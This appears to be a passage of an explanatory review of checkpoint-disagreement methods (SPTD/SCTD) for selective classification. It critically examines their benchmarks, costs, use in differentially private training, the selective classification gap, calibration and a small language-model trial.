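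Replacing softmax response with a score based on the network's raw outputs is a simple change that might reduce this problem. With three or more classes, the scale of the raw outputs can affect how softmax response ranks inputs. Suppose the outputs are 3, 2 and −10 for one input and 3, 1.5 and 1.5 for another. Softmax response gives the first input 73% and the second 69%. Doubling all the raw outputs leaves the predicted classes unchanged but raises the confidences to 88% and 91%, which reverses the order. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies this sensitivity as a serious weakness of softmax scores, including the one that Feng and colleagues recommend, and proposes scores based on the raw outputs instead.

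*How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) reports that a simple correction of this kind, applied to a finished network, can greatly improve its selection. The 2025 benchmark includes no such correction. This is an important gap because a corrected softmax score would share SPTD's main advantage of needing no retraining. It would also need no checkpoints and only one pass through the network. SPTD may still be better than a corrected score, but a lead over uncorrected softmax response doesn't prove it.

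### Thresholds and tuning

Rabanser and colleagues set their thresholds on the test images, as earlier studies had done. A deployed system can't do this, so they ran two checks. In the first, they set the threshold on half of the test images and measured the results on the other half, using five different splits. In the second, they set the threshold on images held out from the training data. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. This is unsurprising, since the threshold determines how many inputs the model answers and doesn't affect their ranking.

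The steepness of the weights, k, affects the order, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain how k was chosen for each dataset. If it was chosen using test results, SPTD had a slight advantage over softmax response, which has nothing to tune. The concern is greatest for Stanford Cars, where k was outside the recommended range.

### Cost

SPTD needs one training run, while the ensemble in these experiments needed ten. Because the two methods are close in ranking, this difference is the strongest practical argument for SPTD.

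The comparison is less favourable at inference. The experiments used 1,600 checkpoints for each CIFAR dataset, 2,200 for Food101 and 800 for Stanford Cars. Running an image through 1,600 checkpoints takes 160 times as much computation as running it through ten networks. A ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes, so storing 1,600 copies takes about 70 gigabytes.

Most of those checkpoints are unnecessary. When Rabanser and colleagues varied the number, ten were enough for competitive results as long as the model abstained on no more than 30% to 50% of inputs. With ten, SPTD needs the same compute per answer as the ensemble. Between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results at all coverage levels, and more than that helped mainly at low coverage.

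Ties probably explain why low coverage needs more checkpoints. With only ten, many easy inputs have no disagreements and get a score of 0, so SPTD cannot rank them. This doesn't matter if the model answers all of them, but if it should answer only the safest 10% of inputs, SPTD needs more checkpoints to tell the tied ones apart.

### Regression, time series and unfamiliar inputs

Deep Gamblers, SAT and softmax response all rely on a list of classes, so they can't be used for regression, where a model predicts numbers. For regression, Rabanser and colleagues compared SPTD with a version of SelectiveNet, deep ensembles, and networks that output a probability distribution instead of a single number. The models predicted Californian house prices, concrete strength and the toxicity of chemicals to fish. SPTD performed about as well as the ensemble, and better at low coverage. The spread of the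 predicted distributions was little use for deciding when to abstain.

The datasets were small. The fish data have 546 examples, a fifth of them used for testing, so a result at 10% coverage depends on about 11 predictions. The experiments still help explain why SPTD works. The networks trained on the whole training set at every step, so random batches could not have made the checkpoints disagree. The useful signal must have come from how late the network settled on each prediction. The Bayesian argument can't account for this signal because it relies on noise from random batches.

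The time series experiments used a forecasting network called DeepAR on data from the M4 forecasting competition and a hospital dataset. The scoring measure penalised prediction ranges for being too wide or for missing the true value. SPTD was again close to the ensemble overall and ahead at low coverage.

The researchers also tested SPTD on inputs unlike the training data. They gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, neither of which has classes for house numbers. In another test they used adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. SPTD's scores separated both kinds from ordinary test images. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because unfamiliar and adversarial inputs come in many forms and they tested only one of each.

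The adversarial test was also easy for SPTD because the attack targeted only the final model. Earlier checkpoints could still predict the original class, and so disagree with the final model. An attacker who knew about the checkpoints could try to fool them as well.

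## Use in private training, later analysis and reception

SPTD needs only one training run, which saves computation and also reduces privacy loss when the training records are confidential. Rabanser, Thudi and Papernot examined this advantage with Abhradeep Thakurta and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Google DeepMind in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, uses the method's second name, SCTD.

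### Why checkpoints cost no extra privacy

People who study a trained model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. The formal definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

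ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. If we ignore δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7 when ε is 1, 20 when it is 3 and 1,100 when it is 7. Every training step uses some of the budget, so engineers stay within it by limiting each example's influence on a step and adding random noise.

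Once a procedure has met this guarantee, any further computation on its results also meets it, as long as that computation doesn't use the training records again. The accounting adds up the privacy loss from every training step, so the guarantee covers the checkpoints as well as the final model. SCTD only compares the checkpoints' predictions for a new input, so it adds no privacy loss. The guarantee covers only the training records, so an engineer who chose the threshold using other confidential records would have to protect those separately.

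An ensemble must split its privacy budget among its members because they all learn from the same records. Training M models with a budget of ε each uses about √M × ε in total. With a joint budget of 1, five models therefore get only about 0.45 each and must train with more noise. SelectiveNet has the same problem, since it needs a new network for each target coverage. Softmax response, Monte Carlo dropout, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training (SAT) need only one run, so SCTD has no privacy advantage over them.

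An ensemble can avoid sharing the privacy budget among its members if each one trains on a separate fifth of the data, because each record then affects only one model. The researchers tried this, but the members had too little data, and the divided ensembles were less accurate and worse at ranking their answers.

### A score for models with different accuracy

Accuracy alignment doesn't work well for comparing privacy levels, because stopping a private training run early uses less of the privacy budget and makes the resulting model more private than intended.

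The researchers instead compared each model with a perfect ranking of its own answers. If a model's accuracy at full coverage is a, a perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 100% at 80% coverage and 89% at 90%. The accuracy-normalised score is the area between this ideal curve and the model's own, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

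This score depends partly on accuracy as well as on ranking. Integrating the formula gives a random ranking a score of −a × ln(a), where a is the model's accuracy. That is 0.07 for a model with 93% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60%. A model that loses accuracy can therefore score worse even if its ranking was random both before and after the loss.

### How far abstention worsens

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN, GTSRB and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The researchers trained without privacy and with privacy budgets of 7, 3 and 1, repeating each setting five times. Following Feng and colleagues, they added the extra loss term to every method and used softmax response to decide when SAT and SelectiveNet abstained. Each ensemble had five members. For SCTD, they saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps, which gave about 1,560 checkpoints per run on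 CIFAR-10.

The May 2023 preprint of *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* used the weights derived from forging, but the conference version used SPTD's current weights.

The table shows how many inputs a private model can answer while matching the accuracy of an ordinary model that answers everything. It compares SCTD with whichever of softmax response, SAT, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles performs best in each case.

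| Dataset | ε = 7: SCTD | ε = 7: best other | ε = 3: SCTD | ε = 3: best other | ε = 1: SCTD | ε = 1: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 86% | 86% | 84% | 81% | 73% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 29% | 20% | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| SVHN | 78% | 74% | 72% | 67% | 59% | 49% |
| GTSRB | 93% | 93% | 83% | 74% | 30% | 20% |

SCTD is ahead in nine of the 12 comparisons, level in two and behind in one. Its lead is generally larger when privacy is stricter. However, on CIFAR-10 the model has to abstain on about three-quarters of the images even with the loosest budget. At ε = 1, SCTD's 4% has a reported spread of four points either way, so the true figure may be zero.

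The accuracy-normalised scores show a similar pattern. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Softmax response: no privacy | Softmax response: ε = 1 | Ensemble: no privacy | Ensemble: ε = 1 | SCTD: no privacy | SCTD: ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.205 | 0.007 | 0.222 | 0.009 | 0.152 |
| SVHN | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
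| GTSRB | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.062 |

With privacy budgets (ε) of 3 and 1, SCTD had the best score of all six methods on every dataset. With a budget of 7 or no privacy, it was best in only four of eight cases. Strangely, SCTD did worse on GTSRB without privacy (0.011, the worst of the six methods) than at ε = 7 (0.005), and the researchers don't explain why.

In his thesis, Rabanser describes the method as robust under differential privacy. This holds only relative to the other methods, because SCTD's score on CIFAR-10 worsened from 0.009 to 0.152.

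The researchers conclude that privacy damages ranking as well as accuracy. The table alone can't establish this, since lower accuracy can also raise the score. A small experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. All three private models misclassified the distant point, and their confidence in the wrong answer grew as the privacy budget shrank. This makes sense because differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, and the model had only one example of the second class.

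Private training may also make softmax response less reliable for rare groups. In another experiment, the researchers removed most of the examples of one class from CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Without privacy, softmax response generally ranked that class's correct answers above its errors. With strict privacy and very few examples, it often ranked the errors higher, so abstaining more could make results for that class worse. The researchers tested only softmax response, so it is unclear whether checkpoints would help.

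### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, asked why real models fall short of the ideal curve. They call the difference between ideal and actual accuracy at a given coverage the selective classification gap, and trace it to five sources:

- **Bayes noise**: some inputs are ambiguous, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify.
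- **Approximation error**: the network is too simple to learn the best possible rule.
- **Ranking error**: the score puts answers that are likely to be wrong ahead of answers that are likely to be right.
- **Statistical noise**: a finite set of test inputs gives an imprecise measurement.
- **Optimisation and shift**: training stops short of the best fit, or new inputs differ from the training data.

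Their experiments support this list of causes. The gap was narrower for larger networks. It was wider when people had labelled the images inconsistently, when the researchers corrupted the images, and when they tested a cancer detector on scans from a different hospital.

The paper also states a theorem that the five sources add up to at least the gap, but the inequality as printed can fail. Suppose every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1, and a classifier always predicts class 1, so it is right 10% of the time. At 10% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 90 percentage points. Under the paper's definitions, Bayes noise contributes 10 points, and approximation and ranking errors contribute nothing. The example involves no shift or optimisation failure, and statistical noise vanishes with enough test data, so the sources total about 10 points.

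The inequality becomes valid if approximation error is defined as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier. Bayes noise and approximation error then add up to the model's total error rate on the inputs it answers, which is always at least as large as the gap. The inequality would hold even without the ranking term, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from bad ranking.

### Why calibration seldom helps

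Many calibration methods keep the order of the confidences, so they leave the gap unchanged. Histogram binning can even make it worse, because it gives all inputs within a range the same confidence and so erases their order.

Temperature scaling is an exception, because dividing all the raw outputs by one number can change the order of the inputs. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 can reorder every pair that changes places at a temperature between those values. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling affects very few inputs because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

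The researchers' experiments are more convincing. With three different networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. SAT reduced the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. They didn't test the other corrections to raw outputs that the 2025 SPTD benchmark left out.

On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, a small second network trained to predict the main network's mistakes from its internal features detected information about errors that softmax response had missed. Such a network could be another alternative to SPTD. It needs labelled examples kept out of the main training, but no checkpoints.

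Rabanser and Papernot did not test checkpoint disagreement. They cite the method as a kind of ensemble, and in their checklist for engineers they recommend late checkpoints to reduce optimisation error. By their reasoning, checkpoint disagreement could also reduce ranking error, because it changes the ranking of inputs.

### A small test on language models

The 2025 analysis includes a trial of two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of language models, on two multiple-choice tests. The models used softmax response on the first piece of their answer. The table gives the area between the ideal and actual curves, the same measure as the 2023 score. The last column divides this area by the area for a random ranking at the same accuracy, using the formula given earlier.

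| Test | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Area | Share of random ranking's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a larger model reduces the gap. The last column suggests that the larger model answered more questions correctly but was no better at ranking its answers. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this kind of measure becomes less informative when accuracy is low, and that it is equivalent to one that Geifman and colleagues proposed in 2019.

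An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model did improve the ranking. The researchers could have saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, but they did not try SPTD, so the trial leaves open whether checkpoint disagreement works for language models.

### Publication and outside scrutiny

NeurIPS accepted the privacy study in 2023, when the method it relied on was still a preprint. A journal published the method in February 2025. The journal asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would find the work interesting. Acceptance suggests that the evidence met that standard, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments.

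The website of ICML, another large machine learning conference, also lists Rabanser and colleagues' work for 2025. The listing doesn't name a track, so it is weak evidence that the work went through another full review. The method is a chapter of Rabanser's thesis. Its external examiner was Aaron Roth, who co-wrote a standard text on differential privacy.

Rabanser, Thudi and Papernot took part in all the tests of checkpoint disagreement described so far. Their co-authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and Ericsson, but no independent group ran any of these tests. The code for the privacy study is public, which makes it easier for an outside group to repeat those experiments.
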